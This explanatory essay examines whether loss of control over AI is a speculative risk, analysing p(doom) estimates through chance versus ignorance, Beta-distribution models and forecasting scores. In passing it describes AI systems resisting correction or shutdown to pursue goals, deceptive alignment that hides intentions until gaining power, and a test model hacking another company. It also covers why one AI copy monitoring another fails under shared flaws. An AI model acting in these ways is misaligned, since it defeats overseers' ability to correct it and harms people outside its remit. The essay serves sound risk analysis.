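# Is loss of control over AI a speculative risk? Chance, ignorance and the meaning of probability estimates

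## Loss of control, probability and the word "speculative"

Loss of control over AI is a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. Alan Turing warned in 1950 that intelligent machines might eventually take control, as Kasirzadeh recounts in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In 1960 Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, cautioned against giving machines purposes that differ from what people want. More recently, AI researchers have begun to express this worry as a percentage called p(doom), an informal name for someone's degree of belief that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disaster.

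In September 2026 these percentages became a public controversy. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at its rival OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the sharpest human minds. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, backed Coxon the next day. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, putting his own estimate above 10% within the next decade, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Hubinger rated the risk from existing models as low. He was concerned about systems that might soon improve themselves, but did not explain how they would cause extinction, according to the news site MyJoyOnline.

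Critics questioned the basis for the number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called it "a hunch with a percent sign" and shortened Hubinger's time frame from a decade to "by 2030". A columnist at the political site Talking Points Memo asked where such estimates came from and argued that the people offering them had no framework for assigning probabilities. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology reissued *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no validated model or method supports the figures.

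Some people who take the danger seriously concede much of this. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, takes up that remark and asks what a sensible estimate would look like. Forecasters normally earn trust by tying a prediction to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting, which is of little use when the prediction is that everyone will die. People inside and outside AI laboratories also interpret the figure differently. Inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts it, while outsiders hear something closer to an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of disaster just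 before takeoff.

The figures in circulation refer to different events. Hubinger's is for the death of all humans within ten years. Hinton's 10% to 20%, as reported by Axios, is for extinction with no deadline. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. The terms need defining before anyone can judge whether such numbers mean anything.

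### From misaligned AI to loss of control

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes misalignment from misuse, where a person with bad intentions directs the system, and from accidents, where the system fails to work as designed. A misaligned system works as designed, but the design did not capture what people wanted, because it is hard to specify an objective completely and correctly. Their example is an agent in a boat-racing game that scored points by circling one area and hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of heading for the finish line.

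Nobody lost control in that case. Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, count misalignment as one possible trigger of a loss of control and plain malfunction as another. They also found that experts disagree about what "loss of control" covers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible, whereas the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment with broad backing, describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues placed twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and by how hard the harm would be to stop, then proposed a scale. It runs from "deviation" (some harm, fairly easy to contain) through "bounded" loss of control (great damage, and containment that is difficult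 and costly but possible) to "strict" loss of control (permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction).

According to Kasirzadeh, the argument that misalignment could lead to the severe end of this scale rests on two theses that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made prominent. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's level of intelligence does not fix its final goals, so a highly capable system could have almost any goal, including a harmful one. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones, since staying switched on and acquiring resources help with nearly any task. If developers build a very capable system and get its goal slightly wrong, correcting it or shutting it down would prevent it from achieving that goal, so a system that plans well would tend to resist both. If it is capable enough,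 it would succeed. In Bostrom's illustration, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips eliminates humans, without malice, so that they cannot deactivate it, and then uses their bodies as raw material.

The two theses alone do not establish the conclusion. Orthogonality is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it leaves open how often real training produces the bad ones. Nor does either thesis show that people would give such a system enough power to do damage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to perform reliably in less important tasks long before an organisation trusts it with consequential decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly ignored traffic laws or stole, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The standard reply is that a system might be deceptively aligned, behaving well under evaluation and changing its behaviour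 once it has acquired power. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that leading models already show some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can detect and treat. People who expect superintelligence doubt that detection would work against a system far more capable than its examiners, and much of the disagreement over p(doom) is about this point.

Risks also differ in how bad the outcome would be. A catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large harm. An existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses the power to shape its own future. The Talking Points Memo column imagines a rogue AI system taking over the electrical grid in the Pacific Northwest and locking everyone else out. That would be a catastrophe, but people would probably get the grid back. Permanent loss of control would count as existential even if nobody died.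 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board in September 2026, distinguishes permanent loss of control from mass death in his own warning. He *expects* that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and writes that most people *could* die if that happened.

### What a 10% can mean

Philosophers and statisticians read probability statements in at least three ways. On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens in the long run. An insurer who gives a driver a 4% chance of an accident this year means that about four in a hundred similar drivers have had one in a year. Those similar drivers are called the reference class. On the physical reading, a probability is a feature of the physical situation, such as the chance that a particular radium atom decays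 within a century. That chance would exist even if the universe contained only one such atom. On the third reading, a probability is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim. Credences are often explained through bets. Someone with a credence of 10% regards £10 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the claim is true.

Hubinger's figure cannot be a frequency, because there is no record of how many past civilisations built superintelligence and survived. There may be a physical chance of AI catastrophe, but nobody has a theory from which to calculate it. The figure is a credence, as his phrase "I personally think" indicates. The Substack essay *We're all going to die?* accepts such numbers as long as everyone understands them as levels of subjective confidence and doesn't read them like lottery odds. Two reasonable people can therefore look at much the same facts and report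 different figures. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, allows at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, because nothing in principle rules it out. A commenter reasons instead that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the chance of it arriving in any particular one is very small.

Credences can be well or badly supported, so calling an estimate a credence does not settle whether to take it seriously. Much depends on the kind of uncertainty behind it. Aleatory uncertainty is treated as chance and remains even when people fully understand the process. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and better information could reduce it.

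Two coins show the difference between chance and ignorance. Their owner knows that the first is fair and that the second has the same face on both sides, but not which face. Before any toss, the sensible credence in heads is 50% for each coin. If both then land heads, the credence in heads on later tosses stays at 50% for the fair coin but rises to 100% for the other, because the first toss revealed which face it has.

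The coins also differ before the first toss if the question concerns more than one toss. The probability of two heads in a row is 25% with the fair coin (½ × ½) but 50% with the fixed coin, because both tosses depend on the same unknown fact. The gap widens with every further toss, which matters for any risk that runs over many years. Looking at both sides of the fixed coin removes all the uncertainty, whereas inspecting the fair coin doesn't help predict the next toss.

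A single percentage for AI catastrophe could reflect either chance or ignorance. Someone might say 10% because they think the outcome depends on chance, with a one in ten probability of disaster. Another person might arrive at the same figure by giving 10% credence to a theory on which disaster is practically certain and 90% to a theory on which it cannot happen. Most actual estimates presumably mix the two, and Hubinger's post does not give the proportions.

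Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the same distinction with an asteroid and nuclear war. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The uncertainty was epistemic because, barring intervention, the asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the question. They argue that if an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war over the next decade at 10%, that number mostly reflects our inability to know how events will unfold, and more observation is unlikely to resolve that uncertainty.

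The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that a god with complete foreknowledge would assign 0% or 100% to the war as well. That is true, and it shows that the distinction between the two kinds of event depends largely on what an inquirer could realistically find out in time. But a practical difference remains, because telescopes could establish the asteroid's course years ahead, while no instrument can reveal a decision that some future leader has yet to make.

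### Three senses of "speculative"

To call loss of control a speculative risk may be to make any of several complaints. One is that the event has never happened. Another is that no accepted model yields its probability. The most damaging is that its mechanism is mere conjecture, a chain of causes whose links have no support in observation or established theory. (In insurance and finance a "speculative risk" is one that may bring either gain or loss, and that meaning has no bearing here.)

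A risk can be open to one of these complaints and not to others. In 1942 scientists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. This had never happened, but the physics was known. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reactions could not release energy faster than the air would dissipate it. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* presents this history as a model of discipline. Nuclear war has a precedent in 1945 and nobody doubts how the weapons work, yet the AI Futures Project cites two groups of skilled forecasters whose estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one differed by a factor of ten.

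Severe loss of control is speculative in that it has never happened, although companies have reported smaller incidents, including one in which a model being tested at OpenAI hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. It is also speculative in that there is no accepted model for calculating its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor stress this point, and the AI Futures Project concedes that the probability is harder to estimate than that of nuclear war, but considers the difference one of degree. The main disagreement is over whether the mechanism is mere conjecture. Researchers have observed misspecified goals and some deception, but the claim that these could lead to a system nobody can stop is still based on argument rather than observation.

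Narayanan and Kapoor use "speculative" in another sense, for risks where there is epistemic uncertainty about whether the true risk is zero. By that definition, YR4 was a speculative risk even though astronomers could calculate the odds of an impact. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk, although forecasters' estimates of its odds differ by more than a factor of ten. The definition describes a kind of uncertainty, not poor evidence, so readers who take "speculative" to mean "flimsy" will infer a stronger criticism than the definition supports.

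"Speculative" describes the evidence for a risk, not the size of the harm, so a risk can be both speculative and catastrophic. "Risk" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a possible event, its cause, its probability, or its expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Kasirzadeh gives the example of a language model that offers wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations, where an average liability claim costs $500,000. The risk is 1% if the word means probability, and $5,000 per consultation if it means expected cost. The Homeland Security News Wire article warns against confusing these meanings, because we can infer little about an outcome's probability from its severity, and because almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when weighed against extinction.

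There are four competing views on what a probability estimate like Hubinger's can justify. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such estimates are too poorly grounded to guide public policy. The AI Futures Project holds that a considered best guess is enough to act on, as it is in other decisions under uncertainty. Others would state how much is unknown separately from the probability, so that readers can tell whether an estimate rests on little evidence or a great deal. Advocates of precaution hold that a credible route to catastrophe justifies protective measures even when nobody can say how likely it is.

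## How the same 5 per cent behaves as chance and as ignorance

The difference between the fair coin and the fixed coin also matters for a risk of disaster that is repeated every month. A thought experiment from online discussion of AI safety imagines a system called SketchyBot, which has a 5% chance of destroying the world if someone runs a single copy for one month. If each month's risk is independent of the others, the world survives five years of running it with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, which leaves a 95% chance of disaster.

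This calculation treats each month as an independent 5% chance of catastrophe. Suppose instead that SketchyBot is either completely safe or certain to destroy the world on its first day, and its developer has a 5% credence that it will destroy the world. The risk in the first month is still 5%. But if the world survives the first day, SketchyBot is safe and the rest of the five years adds no risk, so the total risk is also 5%.

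### From one month to sixty

Between these extremes, SketchyBot might have a constant but unknown monthly rate of disaster. A Beta distribution can conveniently describe this ignorance. Beta(a, b) spreads belief over all rates between 0 and 1, with an average of a/(a + b), and bunches more tightly around that average as a + b grows.

Beta(1, 19) and Beta(0.1, 1.9) both average 5%, but they describe very different opinions. Someone with Beta(1, 19) thinks the rate is probably a few per cent a month, with only about 2% credence that it is below 0.1% and practically none that it is above 50%. Someone with Beta(0.1, 1.9) thinks SketchyBot is probably very safe but has a small chance of being very dangerous. They have 55% credence that the rate is below 0.1% and about 2% that it is above 50%.

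The five-year risk follows from the way a safe month changes these beliefs. The height of the Beta curve at a rate p is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1).

If the true rate is p, the chance of a safe month is 1 − p. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, therefore multiplies the curve by 1 − p after each safe month. That raises the second exponent by one and turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a, b + 1). After k safe months the average rate, which is also the risk for the following month, is

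a/(a + b + k).

The chance of getting through that month is (b + k)/(a + b + k). Multiplying these chances together gives the probability of surviving n months:

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1).

For Beta(1, 19) and 60 months, the product is 19/20 × 20/21 × … × 78/79. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 19/79, or 24%, so the risk of disaster is 76%. The same formula gives a risk of 31% for Beta(0.1, 1.9).

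| What the developer believes | Risk in month 1 | Risk within 12 months | Risk within 60 months | Risk in month 13, after 12 safe months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is exactly 5% a month | 5% | 46% | 95% | 5% |
| The rate is unknown: Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 39% | 76% | 3.1% |
| The rate is unknown: Beta(0.1, 1.9) | 5% | 20% | 31% | 0.7% |
| SketchyBot is either safe or fatal at once | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0% |

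The top and bottom rows are the two ends of a single scale. If the average stays at 5%, the Beta curve narrows to a known rate as a + b grows without limit. As a + b shrinks towards zero, probability concentrates on two extremes: SketchyBot is either harmless or immediately fatal. A first-month risk of 5% is compatible with a five-year risk anywhere from 5% to 95%, even if everyone agrees the rate is constant. If the rate rises, perhaps because users give the system more access over time, the five-year risk could be higher still.

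When the rate is unknown, the risk still approaches 100% over time, because any constant rate above zero eventually brings disaster, but this can take a very long time. The risk passes 50% in the fourteenth month with a known 5% rate and reaches 50% after 19 months with Beta(1, 19). With Beta(0.1, 1.9), it takes about 126 years to reach 50%.

Ignorance of SketchyBot's rate lowers the long-run total risk. Worlds in which the rate is high mostly end in the first few months, so a world that survives for a year probably has a low rate. If the developer already knows the rate, survival provides no new information about it. The thirteenth month is then as dangerous as the first, and twelve safe months are no reason to feel reassured.

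How much reassurance a safe month gives depends on whether it tested the system. A month in which SketchyBot had no opportunity to do damage is weak evidence about what it would do if it had one, and a dangerous system might behave well for a time to gain trust. Similarly, if the danger begins only with superintelligence, years of safe operation by weaker AI systems do not count as safe months in this calculation, because no superintelligence has been switched on yet.

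Estimates like Hubinger's need different handling because they already cover a whole decade, so nobody should compound them within it. Whether to compound them becomes a question when people extend them to longer periods. For example, if a round 10% risk over one decade comes from a constant yearly chance, the risk over two decades is 19%. If the 10% instead reflects ignorance about a single fact that the first decade will reveal, the risk over two decades is still 10%.

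### Copies share what nobody knows

Companies run many copies of the same AI model at once, so the difference between chance and ignorance matters for the number of copies as well as the number of months. If each copy has an independent 5% chance of causing disaster in a month, running 60 copies for one month is as dangerous as running one for 60 months. If the 5% instead reflects uncertainty about whether SketchyBot is safe or fatal, then either every copy is safe or every copy is fatal, and running more copies adds no risk. Unlike running one copy for longer, though, running many at once brings all the exposure at the same time, which leaves researchers no time to learn anything in between.

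Shared ignorance raises the estimated risk when one copy is supposed to guard against another. Suppose a milder system's failures do serious harm only if nothing stops them, and a developer assigns a second copy to watch the first. Each copy has a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both copies fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If both depend on the same unknown flaw, they fail together with probability 5%, and the second copy does not reduce the risk. If the copies share an unknown failure rate that follows Beta(0.1, 1.9), the probability that both fail is 1.8%, about seven times the figure under independence.

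Engineers know this problem from buildings and machines. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that analysts who misjudge which kind of uncertainty they face may overlook this dependence. Their two simple examples, about systems with several parts and reliability over time, correspond to the copies and the months here.

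The correlation can also extend from copies of one model to models made by rival companies. If it is uncertain whether a particular training method produces systems with the intended goals, the answer is the same for every model trained by that method. Five companies using it would therefore add less risk than five independent gambles, but they would also provide less protection if people were counting on one company's AI to contain another's.

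### Independence makes risks add up

The calculation 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ requires the risk in each month to be independent of what happened in the others, and risks that come from chance need not be independent. So it isn't quite right that chance compounds and ignorance doesn't, as SketchyBot roughly suggests.

Suppose training is partly random, and one run in twenty produces a system with fatal goals. That is clearly a matter of chance, but the chance operates only once, during training. The system's goals are then set, so running it for another year does not create another 5 per cent chance that they are fatal.

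Risk from chance can also be concentrated at the start. New hardware and newly installed code, for example, fail most often soon after they go into use. If SketchyBot's monthly risk started at 5% and halved every month, the total risk would stay just under 10% however long it ran, even though all of it would come from chance.

Conversely, risk that comes from ignorance can compound. Suppose a system has the right goals but gives a disastrous response to 1% of possible questions, and nobody knows which ones. The system isn't random, since the same question always gets the same response. But for users, each new question carries a roughly independent 1% risk, and after 100 questions the chance of having asked at least one harmful question is about 63%.

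Nor does adding ignorance always lower the total, as a comparison of the table's top row with the others might suggest. It depends on where the estimate starts. Consider a developer who is sure that SketchyBot is either safe or fatal at once, and so puts the five-year risk at 5%. A colleague persuades them to give 10% credence to a different theory, on which the system carries a fresh 5% risk every month. The first-month risk doesn't change, but the five-year risk rises to 14% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%). Had the developer started out certain of the fresh monthly risk, giving some credence to the safe-or-fatal theory would have lowered the total. (A similar question arises for arguments that multiply the probabilities of several steps.)

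People can avoid this problem by directly estimating the probability that a system will *ever* cause a disaster during the time they intend to use it, instead of compounding a monthly rate. Most people probably have better intuitions about that overall probability. But the monthly rate is still useful, because people can choose how long to run a system. If the rate is known to be 5%, running SketchyBot for six months instead of sixty reduces the risk from 95% to 26%. If SketchyBot is instead either safe or fatal on its first day, stopping early doesn't reduce the risk.

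### What research can do to the number

Research cannot lower a risk estimate on average, even though people often describe it as reducing epistemic uncertainty. If a perfect test could reveal whether SketchyBot is safe or fatal, the developer's 5% estimate would have a 95% chance of falling to zero and a 5% chance of rising to 100%. The average of these results is still 5%. A developer who expected the test to lower the estimate on average would have reason to lower it before running the test.

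The test is valuable because the developer can avoid the risk by leaving SketchyBot off if the result is bad. Even a test that caught only four out of five fatal systems, with no false alarms, would cut the risk to about 1% after a pass. With a known rate of 5% a month, a test has nothing comparable to find, so the developer has to redesign the system, run it for less time or not run it.

The official impact odds for the asteroid 2024 YR4 show how such a probability changes as evidence comes in. Astronomers discovered the asteroid on 27 December 2024 and estimated it to be 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to do severe damage to a local region. Over the next two months, the estimated probability that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 rose, peaking at 2.8% on 18 February 2025, according to the European Space Agency (ESA)'s *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*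 (2025). NASA's *Dark Skies Bring New Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4, Lower Impact Probability* (2025) gives NASA's figure for the same day as 3.1%, the highest it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. One more night of observations brought NASA's figure down to 1.5%. By 25 February ESA's figure was 0.001%, and NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* puts the final figure at 0.004%.

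The asteroid stayed on the same course while new observations narrowed the range of courses it could be on. Suppose that astronomers can narrow its position on the critical day to a strip 100 times as wide as the Earth, that every position in the strip is equally likely, and that the Earth lies somewhere inside it. The probability of impact is 1%. Better observations then halve the width of the strip. If the Earth is still inside, which will happen half the time, the probability doubles to 2%. Otherwise it drops to zero. An asteroid that is going to miss can therefore look more and more threatening until the observations suddenly rule out a collision. ESA describes this rise and fall as a well-understood pattern, and NASA notes that several earlier objects had appeared on its risk list and then dropped off as data came in.

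So the 3% estimate was not a mistake, and the rise towards it was not a reason to expect a further rise. Although the estimate reflected ignorance, it rested on an accepted theory of how asteroids move and on a record of similar objects, and it was useful for deciding where to point telescopes. Estimates of AI risk therefore can't be dismissed merely because they express ignorance. But the asteroid case does not support the AI estimates themselves, which have neither an accepted theory nor a comparable record behind them. A p(doom) that rises for several years might be about to collapse, as the asteroid's probability did, but nobody has shown that any forthcoming observation could settle the question as clearly.

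### Is the distinction in the world or in the model?

All of this assumes that chance and ignorance are different things, as the usual definitions do. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) says that more data may improve an estimate of how widely outcomes vary but cannot remove the variation. *Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty in Reliability Analysis* says that the two have different sources and fundamentally different meanings but are usually mixed. For example, engineers treat the wind on a building as random, but they have to estimate its statistics from limited records, so they are also partly ignorant of how it varies.

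Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if they don't. Two competent people can therefore classify the same uncertainty differently. For example, a researcher who expects to be able to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings would call the uncertainty about those goals epistemic, while a colleague who thinks this is hopeless might treat it as chance.

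The classification can also change with the question. Slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) give the example of a crack spreading through a weld, which depends on local conditions such as the copper content of the metal. If an engineer asks about a randomly chosen spot, those conditions vary from place to place and the uncertainty is aleatory. If the question is about one particular spot, the conditions there are a definite fact that somebody could in principle find out, so the uncertainty is epistemic. (The slides call the terminology "a source of angst" but report that the distinction has proved useful.)

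AI training works in much the same way. If a training run produces fatal goals one time in twenty, the 5% describes chance before the run. Afterwards, the system has particular goals, and the same 5% describes the developer's ignorance of them. In principle, the developer can now inspect the system, which was impossible before it existed.

A panel of the US National Research Council reviewed a method for assessing earthquake hazards that required analysts to keep uncertainty due to chance strictly separate from uncertainty due to ignorance. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* compares two ways of modelling earthquakes at a site in the eastern United States. One treats earthquakes as random events scattered evenly over a region. The other assumes a set of faults whose number, location and state of stress are unknown. Since so little is known about the faults, both models give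 about the same average hazard, but far more of the uncertainty counts as epistemic in the second. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally due to ignorance.

It also doubted that the distinction should affect decisions. The uncertainty about a coin flip is aleatory before the flip and epistemic once the coin has landed under someone's hand, but no sensible person would change their bet between the two moments.

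This is right about a single bet, but SketchyBot involves many bets, and the same unknown fact affects all of them. The developer needs the probability of a disaster over the whole five years, and can base a decision on that figure without labelling any part of it as chance or ignorance. But they will get the figure wrong if they ignore the connection between the months, and asking which is which is a good way to notice that connection. The panel allows for this, since it holds that analysts can do without the labels provided they account for all the uncertainty.

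Chance and ignorance can give the same probabilities for a single copy of SketchyBot. If the monthly risk is an unknown rate with a Beta(1, 19) distribution, the probability of disaster in the next month is 1/(20 + k) after k safe months. Another version of SketchyBot could have no unknown rate, only chance, with a risk that really does fall by this formula as each copy settles in. The two versions have the same probability of disaster in every month, so no record of a single copy's survival could tell them apart. The risks differ for a new copy. If the rate is unknown, twelve safe months with the old copy are also evidence about the new one, which starts at 3.1%, whereas if the risk falls as each copy settles in, the new copy starts again at 5%.

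So the distinction is partly about the world and partly about the people studying it. Two copies depend on the same underlying fact if their developers built them that way, and that fact is uncertain only for as long as the developers don't know it.

The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved a related theorem about belief. Suppose someone thinks that the order of safe and disastrous trials in an indefinitely long sequence does not affect the sequence's probability. Their beliefs are then mathematically equivalent to uncertainty about a fixed but unknown rate, even if they do not believe that any such rate exists. The National Academies panel observes that the theorem provides a way to combine the two sorts of uncertainty but not to separate them in practice.

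Machine-learning researchers use the terms to describe how far a model's predictions can be trusted, and they have run into similar difficulties. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) identifies incoherence in how the field discusses them and suggests that two categories are too few for all the quantities researchers care about. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives an example much like the safe-or-fatal SketchyBot. A learner has ruled out every theory except two, one on which an event is certain and one on which it is impossible. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is as large as it could be if the term means disagreement between the remaining theories, but close to zero if it means the number of theories remaining.

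A common formula for the disagreement version splits the total uncertainty about an outcome into two parts: the average uncertainty that would remain if the rate were known, and the remainder, which is counted as epistemic, or due to ignorance. For SketchyBot's first month, ignorance makes up none of the uncertainty when the rate is known, about 11% with Beta(1, 19), about 47% with Beta(0.1, 1.9) and all of it when the system is either safe or fatal. Even an 11% share lowers the five-year risk from 95% to 76%, so a little ignorance about the rate matters over a long period. The split is harder to measure in real systems. ICLR describes tests of twelve methods in which the estimates of the two parts were so strongly correlated that they seemed to measure much the same thing.

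The panel does identify one way ignorance should affect a decision. If nobody expects to learn much during the life of a project, its owners should use the current average estimate of the hazard. If the estimate is likely to change, they should allow for that, because strengthening a finished building after the estimate rises costs a great deal, while a fall in the estimate saves them little. On this view, how much people might learn while they can still change course matters more than the total amount they don't know. Someone who quotes a 5% or 10% risk from AI could therefore usefully add what they expect to find out, by when, and whether people could still switch the system off at that point.

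## The view that the estimates are too speculative to guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor first set out their case against p(doom) in July 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In the preface to the October 2026 reissue, they say that numerical forecasts are generally a good thing and that they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead. Narayanan advises an expert panel on AI run by the Forecasting Research Institute. They also don't object if academics or companies find estimates of extinction risk useful. Their advice is for people who are given these estimates, especially policymakers, who may assume that a percentage comes from a tested method because almost every other forecast they see does.

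### Past cases, theory and judgment

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can appeal to past cases, to a theory or to their own judgment. Choosing which past cases to use as the reference class always takes some intuition, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as a bigger problem for some forecasts than for others. For car accidents, they suggest, a different choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Reference classes are harder to find for political events. Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasters' accuracy for decades, notes that no country had left the eurozone by 2015, but that people could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations or forced currency conversions. For AI extinction, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Most of the uncertainty is about how likely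 people are to build superintelligence or to lose control of it, and we can't estimate that from any of these cases.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is to estimate the amount of computation in a human brain and predict when computers will match it. Even if the assumptions held, this method would predict when capable AI would arrive, but not whether people could control it.

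That leaves judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In one long forecasting tournament in 2022, estimates from worried AI experts were at least a hundred times as high as those from unworried professional forecasters. The participants' written reasons were much like anyone else's speculation. One was that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity. Better models would not entirely solve the problem, because no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong. A careful forecaster has to allow for that possibility, so the final estimate still depends on a guess.

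This shows that nobody can derive a figure like 10%, but not that judgment is worthless. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that readers would dismiss their estimate if they put the chance of aliens landing within ten years at 80%. But there is no reference class for alien landings either, so readers who dismiss the figure are relying on their own judgment that it is much too high.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

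Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government acting on a forecast owes people an explanation, because a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The need for an explanation is greatest when a policy imposes a heavy burden that falls unevenly. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The restriction would burden the people and companies who benefit from such models, and an expert's hunch gives them no reason to accept it.

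In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they add that people do seem to react this way. The coalition that opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024 included companies protecting their interests. But in the two authors' experience, many of the scholars who joined it mainly thought the state was overstepping its authority based on premises they did not share.

This argument would hold even if the estimates were accurate, which makes it harder to answer than the complaint about methods. But it also applies to AI companies. A developer that builds a possibly lethal system relies on the controversial belief that the system is safe enough, and imposes the risk on people who reject that belief. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford who is just as sceptical of p(doom), told The Irish Times in September 2026 that the people who bear most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the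 decisions. She compared the executives to bankers before the financial crisis of 2008. Many states already require drug makers to show that a product is safe before they sell it. So the principle obliges governments to justify restrictions, but it does not show that companies may build superintelligence without justifying it.

### Why a good track record doesn't help

People often trust forecasters who have been right before, even without an explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons not to do so for extinction caused by AI. Someone who is good at calling elections may have no skill at predicting alien landings, and extinction caused by AI is about as far as alien landings are from the questions on which forecasters have built their records. Forecasts for 2100 also take too long to check, and the usual scoring rules barely penalize errors about rare events.

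Two scoring rules are in common use. Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability q. The Brier score is the squared error, (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, and scores closer to zero are better. A forecaster who says 90% gets a Brier score of 0.01 and a log score of −0.11 if the event happens, and 0.81 and −2.30 if it doesn't.

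Suppose two forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. How many forecasts would each have to make for there to be a 95% chance that F's average score is better?

Call G's floor ε, here 0.01. The two differ only on events with a true probability p below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On each of these, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (ε − p)². The expected gap in log score is

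p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

Averaging over the rare events, and then multiplying by ε to spread the gap over all events, gives F's lead.

| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average lead on events below 1% | about ε/4, or 0.0025 | ε²/3, or 0.000033 |
| F's average lead over all events | about ε²/4, or 0.000025 | ε³/3, or 0.00000033 |
| Order of magnitude of forecasts needed | 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million | 1/ε⁶, or a trillion |

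The last row depends on how much luck affects the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of scores on individual questions at about 0.1, so the average over N forecasts fluctuates by roughly √(0.1/N). F's lead is visible only once that fluctuation is much smaller than the lead. Keeping all the constants in the calculation raises the requirement to roughly two billion forecasts for the log score and two trillion for the Brier score.

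These enormous numbers assume that F and G forecast *different* events. Most of the noise comes from luck on ordinary questions, which cancels out if both forecasters answer the same questions, leaving only the rare events to separate them. About 100,000 shared questions would then be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of them would concern events rarer than 1%. A simpler test is to gather all the events to which G gave 1% and count how many happened. If the true probability of each were 1%, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none in 300. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the problem when they call systematic overestimation of rare events "simply empirically undetectable". But nobody has 300 settled forecasts of events that resemble AI extinction, so their conclusion still holds for p(doom).

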